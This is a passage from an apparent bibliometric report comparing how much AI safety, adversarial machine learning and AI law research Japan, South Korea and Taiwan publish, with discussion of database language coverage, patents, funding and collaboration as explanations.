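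Japan's share of effort is low by European and North American standards but ordinary for a large Asian producer. All the Western countries in the table have an index of 0.8 or above. China and India are slightly below Japan, and South Korea is probably close to it, so an explanation that applied only to Japan would not account for the low shares elsewhere in Asia. Singapore appears to be an exception, judging by its conference papers, though ETO's top-ten lists don't show its share of effort.

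The share is also rising. Between 2019 and 2024, Japan's output of AI articles grew by 14% and its output of safety articles by 130%, so the share of effort about doubled. If growth was steady, Japan's share rose from about 1.1% to 2.2%, while Germany's rose from 2.9% to 4.8%. Japan's share therefore grew faster than Germany's, but the gap between them widened in percentage points.

Japan publishes few safety articles for its size, but they are cited more on average than the rest of its AI research. Its safety articles average 26.9 citations, nearly twice the 13.9 for its AI articles as a whole. That ratio is the highest among the nine countries with both figures. China is next at about 1.6, and Germany's ratio is only 1.2. However, at most 10.6% of Japan's safety articles are highly cited, which is only just above the world average of 10%.

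At the six conferences, Japan had 36 responsible AI papers in 2024 and at most 29 in 2025, although the total for all countries grew by 19%. This could be a real decline, but counts this small can easily differ by seven from year to year by chance. It is more certain that Japan's output is low than that it is falling. Even if Japan had 29 papers in 2025, Germany would have more than three times as many per person, and Canada more than five times as many.

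### South Korea

South Korea is harder to judge because its total isn't in ETO's top-ten list. It ranks tenth for highly cited safety articles, with 99. If it has at most 931 safety articles in total, at least 10.6% of them are highly cited, which is the most that Japan's share could be.

South Korea's missing total of AI safety articles can also be estimated from its 99 highly cited ones. Of its 47,772 articles on AI in general, 6,908 (14.5%) are highly cited. In the seven countries with all the necessary figures, the highly cited rate in safety is between 0.70 and 1.04 times the rate in AI as a whole. If South Korea is like them, about 10% to 15% of its safety articles are highly cited, which implies a total of roughly 660 to 980. Since the total can't be above 931, the likely range is about 660 to 930.

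That is about 13 to 18 articles per million people. South Korea would be around the level of France and Italy or a little below, at roughly half Germany's rate and about twice Japan's. Its index would be between 0.45 and 0.64.

The index can also be calculated from highly cited articles alone, because ETO gives South Korea's totals for both safety and AI as a whole. South Korea's 99 highly cited safety articles are 1.4% of its highly cited AI articles, compared with about 3.1% for the world, so its index is 0.46. By the same calculation, the index is 1.23 for the United States, 0.99 for Germany, 0.94 for Canada, 0.72 for the United Kingdom, 0.58 for Italy and 0.49 for China. A count of 99 could easily be ten higher or lower by chance, but that would move South Korea's index by only about 0.05, which would still leave it below Italy's.

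South Korea publishes more AI articles per person than the United States or Germany, so its safety figure is low entirely because a smaller share of those articles is about safety. Japan publishes fewer AI articles per person than either country and also devotes a smaller share of them to safety.

South Korea does much better at the conferences. It had 57 papers in 2025, or 1.1 per million people, which put it ahead of Germany and not far behind Canada. It also nearly matched the United States, but the American figure for 2025 may be too low. The American rate was previously 2.0 per million or more, about twice South Korea's 2025 rate.

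South Korea's figure may also be unreliable. The country had at most 31 papers in the 2024 list, so its count rose by at least 84% in a year. Even if the 2024 figure also needs raising by a fifth, the increase is still more than 50%. Either South Korean researchers published many more such papers in 2025, or Stanford HAI changed how it assigns papers to countries. One possible error is crediting authors to the university where they first studied. This would inflate South Korea's total as well as China's, because many Korean AI researchers work in the United States. Another year of data should show whether the higher level lasts.

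Even with these doubts, it is fairer to call South Korea's output of safety research low for a country with so much AI research than "remarkably low" overall, because its output per person is similar to that of some large European countries.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is missing from all of these lists, but its absence from ETO's top ten doesn't show whether its output is low for its size. Taiwan would need about 40 safety articles per million people to make the top ten, and of the ten countries listed, only Australia reaches that rate, with about 44. Taiwan would have about 840 articles if it published as much per person as the United Kingdom and about 175 at Japan's rate, and neither total would put it on the list.

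The 2025 conference list is a little more informative, because the last country on it had only 29 papers. Taiwan is not on the list, but would have had about 35 papers at the United Kingdom's rate per person and 19 at Germany's. Taiwan therefore probably publishes fewer papers per person at these conferences than the United Kingdom, and certainly far fewer than Singapore, but it could be level with Germany.

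Taiwan's index could vary widely. Suppose Taiwan published 20,000 AI articles between 2019 and 2024. Its index would be 0.49, slightly below Japan's, if 300 of them were about safety, and 0.98, between those of France and the United Kingdom, if 600 were. Either total is consistent with Taiwan's absence from the lists.

Taiwan's absence from *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis* is also weak evidence about its output. The study covers eleven countries and the EU, and leaves out countries whose shares were too small to affect its comparisons. But it also selects countries for their importance in AI policy, and it includes Singapore, which has only 0.85% of the world's AI papers. Taiwan could have a larger share than Singapore and still be missing.

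The gap seems to come more from unpublished figures than from a lack of data. ETO's *Singapore's no exception* compares AI research collaboration around the Pacific and treats Taiwan as a separate entry in ETO's Country Activity Tracker. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2026) uses the tracker's counts for 2016 to 2024. Those counts cover AI as a whole, so a count of Taiwan's safety articles from the same corpus is still missing.

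The UN and other international organisations also often leave Taiwan out of global assessments of AI, as Kai-Shen Huang and Hsin-Ta Tsai point out in an article listed on The Diplomat's *Taiwan data protection* page. If Taiwan is missing from an international ranking, the ranking may not cover it.

### Research on attacks

The results for Japan and South Korea look different for adversarial machine learning, which includes research on attacks against AI systems and defences against them. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 930 articles on it from South Korea, 905 from Germany, 867 from Canada and 710 from Japan. Dividing by each country's AI output, as before, gives these indexes:

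| Country | AI safety | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Canada | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| South Korea | at most 0.64 | 1.08 |
| United Kingdom | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Germany | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Japan | 0.53 | 0.69 |

South Korea is slightly above the world average on this measure and level with Canada. It also matches the United States at about 18 articles per million people. Japan and Germany both remain below average, at similar levels.

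The gap between Germany and Japan in AI safety must therefore come mostly from topics other than adversarial machine learning. Even if every German article on adversarial machine learning counted as safety research, at least 1,683 of Germany's safety articles would be about something else. Japan has at most 931 safety articles on other topics, and probably fewer. These topics likely include explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human values, but ETO's country totals don't separate them.

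South Korea's good result may partly reflect adversarial research with goals other than safety. Still, if "AI safety" mainly means protection against attack, there is no reason to call South Korea's output low.

Japan's output on adversarial machine learning grew by 12% from 2019 to 2024, about as fast as its AI research overall. The rapid growth in its safety articles must therefore have come largely from other topics, which are also the ones where it is furthest behind. South Korea's output on adversarial machine learning grew by 64%, less than the 87% for its AI research overall, so its specialisation in the topic is declining.

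### AI law and governance

These figures don't measure research by legal scholars, most of which ETO leaves out. Japan could publish little on the safety of AI systems and a lot on the law, or the reverse. The Athens study is about law but gives no national totals, so the best available counts come from Kim and colleagues. They sorted 510 papers on high-risk and banned uses of AI by the corresponding author's country.

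Taiwan has 9 of these papers. Japan and South Korea are missing from the overall ranking that includes Taiwan, so neither should have more than 9. In the breakdown by type of AI system, South Korea has 4 papers on systems that manipulate people and 2 on predictive policing, for a rough minimum of 6 unless a paper appears in both categories. Japan has 2 on manipulation, so its rough minimum is 2.

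| Country | Papers | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 50 | 0.7 |
| Taiwan | 9 | 0.4 |
| United States | 84 | 0.25 |
| Germany | 20 | 0.24 |
| South Korea | about 6 to 9 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Japan | 2 to 9 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

Taiwan has more papers per person than the United States or Germany. It has only 9 papers, so the order could easily be different in another sample, but there is no sign here of low output. The result doesn't seem to depend on education papers, which made up much of China's total. Of Taiwan's 9 papers, 3 are on systems that manage workers and 3 are on access to essential services.

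Japan's output is low in this sample even at its upper limit of 9 papers, since Germany would still have more than three times as many per person. Japan had about 3% of the world's AI papers in 2025, and the same share of the 510 papers in this sample would be about 15. Chance could explain a count of 9 instead of 15, but not a count of 2.

The expected number for South Korea is also about 15, or perhaps 13, since its share of AI papers was smaller a few years earlier. Its true total is lower, at about 6 to 9. Chance could explain a total of 9 but probably not 6. Assigning papers by corresponding author may also hide some Korean work, because a paper from a project led from abroad isn't counted for South Korea even if a Korean scholar contributed. The team that made the count is unlikely to have made errors from unfamiliarity with Korean institutions, since it works at UNIST, a South Korean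 university, according to Kim and colleagues' entry in the university's repository.

Japan's output is low for its size in both technical safety and governance, though papers missing from the databases could change this conclusion. South Korea's technical safety output is low only relative to its large AI output, and the evidence that its governance output is low is based on a handful of papers. The evidence for Taiwan is the weakest, and the only governance count that includes it suggests that its output is not low for its size.

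## Research that the databases miss

Kim and colleagues counted between 6 and 9 governance papers from South Korea and between 2 and 9 from Japan. With totals this small, a dozen papers missing from the database could change the conclusion. The comparison is skewed if the database misses more papers from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan than from countries like Germany and Canada. For papers in national languages, there is good evidence that it misses more from Japan and South Korea.

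### Papers in Japanese, Korean and Chinese

All the large databases consist mostly of papers in English, but to different degrees:

| Database | Share in English |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 96% |
| Scopus | 90% |
| Dimensions | 86% |
| OpenAlex | 75% according to its labels, about 68% after manual checks |

The first three figures come from *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020), which used a version of Web of Science without its Emerging Sources index, where languages other than English are probably more common. The OpenAlex figures come from *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024), in which Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues sampled 6,836 articles and, where they could, compared the language of the full text with OpenAlex's label.

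The choice of database matters far more for East Asian languages than for European ones. Céspedes and colleagues found that German and French papers are about 4 times as common in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, while Japanese papers are 31 times as common and Korean papers 60 times. A count from Web of Science, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, is therefore likely to miss a much larger share of the Japanese and Korean literature than of the German. Web of Science also hosts a separate Korean index, according to *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes* (2019), but a search of the main collection alone leaves it out.

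Koundouri and colleagues used OpenAlex, so the database itself was less of an obstacle. Social science also makes up a larger share of the open-access journals in OpenAlex than of those in Scopus or Web of Science, according to *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (2024). The search terms could still be a problem. Many Korean journals print an English title and abstract, but a search with English keywords would miss any article that has neither. ETO's safety count has a similar limit.

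The evidence on how OpenAlex labels the language of Korean papers is a little contradictory. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that it wrongly labels 3.6 million of them as English. But *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* sampled 200 English-labelled papers from South Korean institutions for each of five years and found few that were in another language.

One possible explanation is that the second sample included only papers that OpenAlex had linked to a South Korean institution. If most of the mislabelled papers have no linked institution, they could not have been in that sample, and they would also be missing from every count by country. The estimate of 3.6 million could also be too high, since it extrapolates from at most about 1,300 papers with an English label.

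### Why law suffers more than computer science

A legal scholar in Seoul who asks whether software is a "product" under South Korea's Product Liability Act writes for Korean judges, ministries and lawyers, who could act on the argument and would probably prefer to read it in Korean. An English version would have few readers. Computer scientists in Seoul, by contrast, write mainly for specialists in their subfield, most of whom work abroad and read English.

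The best measurements of this difference are from mainland China. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAlex with the Chinese database Wanfang for 1,987 Chinese-language core journals.

| Field | Journals that OpenAlex covers | Articles it has from those journals |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and law | 15% | 18% |
| Industrial technology | 34% | 27% |
| All fields | 37% | 24% |

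Multiplying the two percentages suggests that OpenAlex has roughly 3% of the core-journal articles in politics and law and 9% of those in industrial technology, if the missing journals are about as large as the others. The true figures are slightly higher, because OpenAlex includes some articles without recording their journal. Only 44% of the articles in OpenAlex have a linked institution. If that rate also applies to law, only about one in eighty politics and law articles could be counted towards China's total.

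CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database, supplied OpenAlex's records for 60% to 70% of the country's papers published between 2003 and 2011. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* shows that this share fell to almost zero by 2016, possibly because CNKI restricted access from abroad. The literature on AI law grew quickly only after 2015, so most Chinese-language articles on the subject appeared too late to enter OpenAlex through CNKI.

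Web of Science misses a large Chinese-language literature. Wuhan University's library (2021) counted AI papers in the humanities and social sciences from 2017 to September 2021. It found 6,188 in CSSCI, a selective index of Chinese-language social science journals. The corresponding Web of Science indexes had 1,159 papers from China and 3,051 from the United States. The two Chinese figures total about 7,300, more than twice the American figure.

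Law is a substantial part of this literature, though most of the papers are on other subjects, with education and library science among the most common. *Research frontiers and trends of artificial intelligence research in China* lists law, philosophy, management and education as the four main disciplines from which scholars in CSSCI journals approach AI. *Current Status and Research Hotspots of Core Journals of Law* examined 13,700 articles from 2016 to 2021 and found AI among the leading topics, along with the new civil code and judicial reform.

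South Korea has a similar domestic literature. *A Study on Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence within Korean Academia* (Song and Kim, 2026) lists 12,069 AI papers from 2002 to 2025 in the Korea Citation Index (KCI), the national index of Korean journals. Social science accounts for 4,338 and engineering for 2,351. The main topics in social science include AI legislation, copyright, data protection and whether an AI system could be a legal person.

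Song and Kim don't count law papers separately, but even a small share would change South Korea's position. South Korea has about 2.6% of the world's AI articles in ETO's data, and the same share of the Athens dataset on AI law would be about 43 papers. That equals 1% of the social science papers in KCI. A fair comparison would also have to add domestic papers from Germany, Russia and every other country, so South Korea's rank would rise less than the increase in its own count suggests.

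The Athens dataset, with 1,639 papers, is fairly small even for this field. *Return of the AI*, by Rosca, Covrig and colleagues, analysed 3,931 journal articles of legal research on AI, more than twice as many. Its definition of the field may be broader, but the difference suggests that the Athens search missed relevant work in English too.

The language gap is much smaller in engineering. ETO counts 47,772 South Korean AI articles from just six years, so adding all 2,351 engineering papers from KCI would raise the total by only 5%. KCI has more AI papers than Song and Kim found, because they searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and would have missed papers that mention only deep learning. Still, South Korean engineers evidently publish most of their AI research where ETO can find it.

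### National databases in Japan and Taiwan

For Japan, the best figures are old and don't cover law. *Study on scholarly journals published in Japan (2)* (Tokizane, 2008) examined 2,655 Japanese journals in science, technology and medicine from 2005. Japanese databases covered 77% of them and Western databases 25%. Western databases covered 68% of the English-language journals, which implies that they covered about 19% of the rest. OpenAlex did not exist then, and coverage has probably improved. But law journals have fewer foreign readers than science journals, so they are unlikely to be covered better.

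Japan's domestic literature is large. CiNii, the national search service for articles, covered about 22 million articles in March 2020, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *CiNii Articles Incorporated Databases*. That figure includes every subject, so it doesn't show how many articles are about AI law. Researchers could find out by searching CiNii and J-STAGE, Japan's main platform for online journals, for the Japanese terms. They would need to remove duplicates and screen the titles, since "AI" and "law" also appear together in articles about software for law firms.

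The same search would be worth doing in Airiti, a Taiwanese database of Chinese-language journals. Taiwan's language gap is harder to estimate than Japan's or South Korea's because the studies that cover Chinese don't report Taiwan separately. Zhang and colleagues examined only journals from mainland China, and Céspedes and colleagues combined the simplified characters used there with Taiwan's traditional ones. Taiwan's journals have their own publishers and databases, so the figure of 3% for politics and law could be very inaccurate for Taiwan.

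### Missing and mistaken countries

A paper that is in the database and matches the search still won't count for any country if its record doesn't list one. *Frontlines and faultlines* reports that 42% of OpenAlex works from 2023 list no country, and its yearly figures imply about 51% for 2015 to 2023. Both figures cover every type of work in OpenAlex. The share is probably lower for journal articles, but it is still high enough to distort a ranking of countries.

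The main problem is matching the affiliation printed on a paper to an institution. OpenAlex lists a country for 89% of the institutions in its register, but its software often fails to link a paper to any of them. Large, well-known universities tend to be easier to match. A paper by a law professor at a small private university in Japan is therefore more likely to be missing from the national count than one by an engineer at the University of Tokyo.

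It isn't clear that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan lose more papers to missing affiliations than other countries. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) calls for better affiliation data, particularly for less visible countries. But the problem also affects Germany. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found missing affiliations even in top journals.

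Country comparisons would be distorted if affiliations were missing more often for some countries than for others. Suppose Japan and Germany each published 100 papers on AI law, and OpenAlex listed no country for 60 of the Japanese papers and 40 of the German ones. Germany would appear to publish 50% more than Japan. A published breakdown of the share of missing affiliations by language and field would show whether this happens.

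Some papers also count for the wrong country. *OpenAlex* (Borrego and Urbano, 2025) describes a record in which the software combined the author's affiliation with institutions from the funding section and several unrelated organisations, including a South Korean pharmaceutical company. It also cites a test in which 24% of the documents found for a French engineering school belonged to other institutions. Such errors can raise or lower a country's count, and two or three of them can change a national total of 30 papers by 7–10%.

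### How databases label Taiwan and Hong Kong

Databases that use standard country codes can count Taiwan and Hong Kong separately from mainland China, but not all sources do. Web of Science normally files Hong Kong under China but lists Taiwan separately, as in Kim and colleagues' results. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately. Adding Hong Kong's 98 responsible AI papers for 2025 to China's 812 would raise China's total by at most 12%.

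The same decision would affect Taiwan much more. Crediting Taiwan's papers to China would barely change China's total but would reduce Taiwan's to zero. A world map would still show the island, but in the colour for the lowest class or for no data. This could produce the "remarkably low output" that Koundouri and colleagues saw. It probably isn't what happened, since OpenAlex uses country codes, but nobody can check without a table of national counts.

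Similar names also cause errors. Two universities are called Soochow University in English, one in Taipei and the other in Suzhou, in mainland China. The one in Taipei is well known for law, so confusing the two could easily affect Taiwan's count of AI law papers. Software can usually tell them apart if the affiliation includes the city, but many records omit it.

### Work outside journals

Much AI safety research never appears in a journal or at a conference. Companies describe tests of new models in system cards, which they release with the models, and publish other results on their own websites. Independent researchers often post on forums. One example is the LessWrong analysis of how much machine learning research concerns safety, which most paper counts would probably miss. Some of this work also comes out as preprints, which the databases can include. No public count includes research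 that companies keep to themselves.

These omissions mostly lower the counts for the United States and the United Kingdom. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and both countries have many independent safety organisations. Including reports from these companies and organisations would therefore widen the two countries' lead over Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

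There is no good estimate of how many such documents exist. A few hundred more would hardly change the American total of 11,829 safety articles, but the number of documents may be a poor measure because a long system card can contain as much testing as several conference papers and still count as one document.

Ministries and standards bodies in many countries publish guidance on how to use AI safely, as do the AI safety institutes of Japan and South Korea. Paper counts leave out nearly all of these documents, and including them would raise the totals of some countries with few journal papers. Journal-based counts also miss the books and commentaries on statutes that legal scholars write. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* describes work other than journal articles as one of the areas where OpenAlex could improve most.

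### Papers written with AI

Paper counts can now also overstate a country's research effort. AI tools have made papers much easier to write, so a country's output can rise without more researchers, money or interest in the subject.

Some of the additional papers may contain important results, since AI has also become very good at mathematics. Reviewers at leading conferences will reject many of the weaker ones. Preprint servers and less selective journals will accept more of them, so the effect is probably larger in a database like OpenAlex, which includes both, than in a count limited to leading conferences.

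This can explain little of the Athens result, because most of those papers date from before AI could do much of the work, but it matters more for future comparisons. AI is especially useful to people who write in a second language, so papers from Japan and South Korea could become more visible in English even if the amount of research there stays the same. A rise in their counts after 2025 would then be weak evidence that the two countries were taking AI safety more seriously.

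### How much of the shortfall this could explain

For technical safety research, missing papers probably explain only a small part of Japan's shortfall. In ETO's data, 1.6% of Japan's AI articles are about safety, compared with 2.5% of Italy's. Missing articles would raise Japan's share only if more than 1.6% of them were about safety. If ETO missed about 11,500 Japanese AI articles, a fifth as many as it found, nearly 7% of them would have to be about safety for Japan to reach Italy's share. That is more than four times the rate among the articles ETO found.

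Japan's output per person is even harder to explain in this way. To match Germany's rate, Japan would need about 2,900 more safety articles, three times as many as ETO found. South Korea's share of effort is also unlikely to change much, since KCI contains few engineering papers compared with ETO's total.

In AI law and governance, missing papers could account for the whole shortfall. If South Korea's share of Kim and colleagues' sample matched its share of AI research, it would have about 15 papers. It has 6 to 9, which is what we would expect if Web of Science missed about half of its papers, on top of what it misses from other countries. That is plausible, given how rare Korean-language papers are in Web of Science. Japan publishes about 3% of the world's AI papers, so it would also be expected to have about 15 of the 510 papers in the sample. It has 2 to 9, which would require an extra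 loss of between 40% and 87%. The lower end is plausible too, but the upper end would need better evidence than a survey of science journals from 2005.

Taiwan's 9 papers are a good result for its size, and the count presumably excludes most of what its legal scholars write in Chinese.

Research on AGI probably falls between the two. Engineers who work on AGI mostly publish in English, but philosophers often don't. Song and Kim found 1,620 AI papers in the humanities in KCI, on topics such as posthumanism and the moral status of machines. An English search for AGI would miss many of these because of their language or because the authors never use the term.

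## Research systems, industry and funding as explanations

Even if the databases included every missing paper, Japan and South Korea would probably still publish less technical safety research than their AI output predicts. The Athens team expected more because it assumed that advanced technology leads to such research. But that depends on who does a country's AI work, what their employers pay them to study, and whom they work with.

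An explanation has to account for both the number of AI papers a country publishes and the share of them about safety. A shortage of professors or money should reduce all of a country's AI papers but leave the safety share roughly unchanged. Japan's AI output and safety share are both low. South Korea publishes more AI articles per person than Germany, so only its low safety share needs explaining. Taiwan's safety share is unknown, so any prediction about Taiwan is hard to check.

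Canada has strong AI research but few companies that build leading models, and its specialisation index for AI safety is 1.10, about twice Japan's.

### Chips, patents and models

Taiwan's strength in AI is mostly in manufacturing. According to Stanford HAI, TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and ASE, another Taiwanese company, is among the main firms that package and test them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those chips.

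The engineers who develop these products study materials, circuits and production methods. A chip does the same arithmetic whether the model running on it is safe or dangerous, so their work gives them little reason to study AI safety. Their employers also prefer patents and trade secrets to papers. If this explanation is correct, South Korea and Taiwan should have many hardware specialists, many patents and comparatively few papers.

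About 20% of the South Korean AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data specialise in hardware, chip design or connected devices, the highest share of any country covered. South Korea also received 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, more than any other country. The figure was 4.7 for the United States, 4.3 for Japan, 1.3 for Germany and 0.6 for the United Kingdom.

Patents from Japan and South Korea also cite research papers unusually rarely. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP, 2025) examined patent families, which are groups of applications for the same invention in at least two countries, in slides on the internationalisation of Japanese research. Between 2012 and 2019, 6.7% of Japan's patent families and 8.7% of South Korea's cited a research paper, compared with 22% of Canada's and almost 24% of those from the United States. Japan's figure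 may be too low because the citation data leave out its own patent office. These numbers cover all technology, not just AI, but they suggest that a country can invent a great deal without publishing much about it.

Dividing patent families by scientific papers gives a rough idea of how far a country's research leans towards industry. The table uses NISTEP's annual averages for patents from 2017 to 2019 and for papers from 2020 to 2022. The notable models come from a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand, as reported by Stanford HAI. The last column repeats the index based on ETO's counts.

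| Country | Patent families per 100 papers | Notable AI models, 2025 | AI safety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 93 | Not listed | 0.53 |
| Taiwan | 48 | Not listed | Unknown |
| South Korea | 39 | 5 | at most 0.64 |
| Germany | 38 | 0 | 1.27 |
| France | 24 | 1 | 0.94 |
| United States | 19 | 50 | 1.48 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Canada | 12 | 1 | 1.10 |
| China | 7 | 30 | 0.48 |

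Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have the highest ratios of patent families to papers, and Canada has one of the lowest. Taiwan has about twice as many patent families as Canada but half as many papers. The explanation fits these four cases well.

Germany doesn't fit this explanation, because its ratio is almost the same as South Korea's but its safety index is at least twice as high. China has both the lowest ratio and the lowest index in the table. A country with an economy built on manufacturing doesn't have to neglect safety research. Manufacturing may even create demand for some of it, since carmakers need evidence that automated driving systems work. But Japan also has large carmakers, so this demand doesn't explain the difference between Japan and Germany.

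South Korea builds AI models as well as memory chips. It released five notable models in 2025, the third most of any country, though one company, LG AI Research, which released four notable models that year, probably accounts for most of them. South Korea publishes much less safety research than Germany or Canada even though it builds more notable models than either, so model building alone doesn't explain how much safety research a country publishes.

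The timing weakens this test. ETO's safety counts end in 2024, and a company that releases a good model in 2025 may publish work on its safety a year or two later. South Korea's count of responsible AI papers at leading conferences jumped in 2025, but the figures for that year are doubtful. The British total of one model is also a poor guide to the work done there, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

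The Athens team's premise looks wrong, at least for hardware. Taiwan's position in the chip industry is a good reason to expect research on semiconductors, but not papers on AGI or liability law.

### Japan's research system

Japan's universities are weaker than its technology companies. *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers*, an article on NISTEP's 2026 indicators, ranks Japan third in the world for research spending and number of researchers, and first for patent families. Japan ranks fifth for scientific papers and thirteenth for papers among the 10% most cited, down from the top four in the early 2000s.

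Most of Japan's research money and researchers are in companies. Businesses employ 531,000 of the country's 706,000 researchers and universities employ 138,000, according to NISTEP's 2025 slides. Yet universities produce 75% of Japan's papers, according to *Toward the Revival of Science*, a data book from Japan's education and science ministry (2026). Japan's total research spending is therefore a poor guide to how many papers to expect.

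The data book also summarises a NISTEP statistical analysis of why the output of Japanese universities rose and fell:

- In the late 1980s and 1990s, output grew with the number of academic staff and doctoral students.
- From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, the number of staff and students grew more slowly, and so did output.
- From the mid-2000s to the early 2010s, output fell because academics spent a smaller share of their time on research.
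- In the 2010s, output stagnated along with research spending and the number of researchers.

Academics in Japan now spend only 30–40% of their working time on research. Japanese universities have 0.05 technicians per researcher, compared with 0.10 in Germany and 0.46 in South Korea. Between 2013 and 2022, the average grant from the main public scheme for individual projects shrank by about 20% after inflation. Its dollar value fell by 36% before adjusting for inflation, which matters to AI researchers who rent computing power from American companies.

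Japan also has fewer young researchers to take up new subjects. It awards 123 doctorates a year per million people, compared with about 280 in the United States and 350 in both South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to NISTEP figures reported by the business magazine Toyo Keizai. The number of people starting a doctorate in Japan fell by 14% over 20 years, and by more than 40% in the humanities and social sciences. The decline in those fields could matter a lot for AI law, where the ministry's figures on laboratory staff aren't relevant. The number of people starting doctorates began to rise again in 2023.

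#### Does the decline explain the gap?

Heavy workloads and small grants explain part of Japan's low output per person. They are a much less convincing explanation for the low share of AI research effort that goes to safety and governance, because they should also reduce the number of papers on other topics, such as computer vision.

Other countries' shares of AI research have also fallen as China and India have grown. Between 2000 and 2025 the British and Japanese shares each fell by about two-thirds and Canada's halved, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis*. Since 2020 Japan has lost about a tenth of its share, less than most countries. The United Kingdom, Germany and the United States each lost about a third, yet the British safety index is twice Japan's.

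South Korea is even clearer evidence that a weak research system is not the main cause of a low share of effort. Its share of effort is low, yet it awards as many doctorates per person as the United Kingdom, its universities have far more technicians than Japan's, and its share of the world's AI papers is rising.

#### New subjects

Japan's limited presence in small, fast-changing research areas is a better explanation. The 2020 edition of NISTEP's map of science groups the world's most-cited papers into 919 research areas. Japanese researchers contributed at least one of these papers in 31% of the areas, compared with roughly 50–60% for British and German researchers. Japanese papers were especially rare in small areas that had few links to other fields and whose topics changed quickly, and were more common in large, stable areas.

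The ministry takes this as a sign that Japanese researchers may be slow to join new and interdisciplinary work. AI safety was a small, fast-changing field for most of the period ETO covers, so a slow start would lower its share of Japanese AI research. A slow start would also fit the recent trend, in which Japan's output of safety articles has grown much faster than its AI output overall.

University rules may contribute. According to the site 客観日本 (2026), Japan's association of national universities asked the government to set student quotas for a whole university instead of each faculty, so that universities can train people for new problems more quickly. It also asked for common rules on research grants, because each ministry has its own forms and reports. A professor who wanted to start an interdisciplinary programme on AI safety would have to deal with both the faculty quotas and the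 differing grant rules.

This evidence is indirect, because the map covers all of science and nobody has shown that Japanese AI researchers avoided safety for these reasons. The data book also has no comparable figure for South Korea or Taiwan.

Japan has lost ground at AI conferences in general. NISTEP, which counted papers by authors' affiliations, found that in 2015 South Korea and Singapore each had about as many papers as Japan, or fewer, at AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS and ICML. By 2024 both had overtaken it. Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers covers three of these conferences, so Japan's poor result in that count partly reflects how few papers its researchers get accepted on any topic.

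### Working with researchers abroad

Researchers often pick up a new subject from a co-author, a former supervisor or a visit to another laboratory. Countries whose scientists work mostly with colleagues at home should therefore be slower to take up AI safety, which grew first in the United States and Britain. NISTEP reports the share of each country's papers from 2019 to 2021, in all fields, that have a foreign co-author.

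| Country | Papers with a foreign co-author | AI safety index |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 72% | 1.05 |
| France | 66% | 0.94 |
| Germany | 63% | 1.27 |
| United States | 46% | 1.48 |
| Japan | 37% | 0.53 |
| South Korea | 33% | at most 0.64 |
| China | 26% | 0.48 |

The three countries below 40% all have a low index, and the four above it have an index of at least 0.94. No other explanation here separates the countries as cleanly. But the same split also divides East Asia from the West, so any other difference between the two regions, such as language or a preference for applied AI research, would produce the same pattern. Seven countries are too few to tell these explanations apart.

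It also matters which countries Japanese researchers work with. In computer science and mathematics, 34% of Japan's international papers have a Chinese co-author and only 18% have an American one. If the rates in the table also hold in this field, about 7% of all Japanese papers in the field have an American co-author. Japanese computer scientists who work with foreigners are most likely to work with people from China, where safety is also a small part of AI research.

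Canada, with only about 40 million people, is the third most common partner of the United States in computer science and mathematics, accounting for 7.8% of American international papers. South Korea is sixth with 4.5%, and Japan isn't in the top ten. China is first by far, so contact with Americans clearly isn't enough on its own to make a country publish much on AI safety and governance. But China is so large that even many joint papers are a small part of its total.

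Part of the effect comes from ETO's use of full counting. If each international paper had just one partner country and the two split the credit equally, Germany would keep about 69% of its count and Japan about 82%. Germany would then have about 3.5 times as many safety articles per person as Japan, down from roughly 4.1 times, so most of the gap would remain. Safety's share of each country's AI papers would hardly change, unless safety papers are much more international than other AI papers.

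### Frontier laboratories and specialist organisations

Much of the best-known work on advanced AI comes from the San Francisco Bay Area and London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research are in Berkeley. Google DeepMind, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute are in London.

Such clusters grow because companies hire people to test and align their models, and some of these people later leave to found their own organisations. Outside groups near the companies can recruit from them and arrange access to unreleased models more easily. A student in Berkeley has several possible employers nearby, while one in Taipei may have to move abroad for the same career. If this explanation is right, all three East Asian economies should produce little safety research, though South Korea's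 output may grow somewhat as its model developers expand.

This explanation also predicts little safety research in Germany and Canada, but that prediction is wrong. Germany has the third-highest number of safety articles in ETO's data, though it produced no notable models in 2025. Canada devotes a larger share of its AI research to safety than the United Kingdom does. The two universities with the most safety articles are Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, and Tsinghua, in Beijing.

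Canada's research grew up around university groups in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. Two prominent Canadian professors, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have become leading voices on the dangers of advanced AI, and Bengio founded a safety nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in 2025. ETO's data begin in 2019, well before either development, so Canada's good result must come largely from ordinary academic work on subjects such as explainability, bias and robustness.

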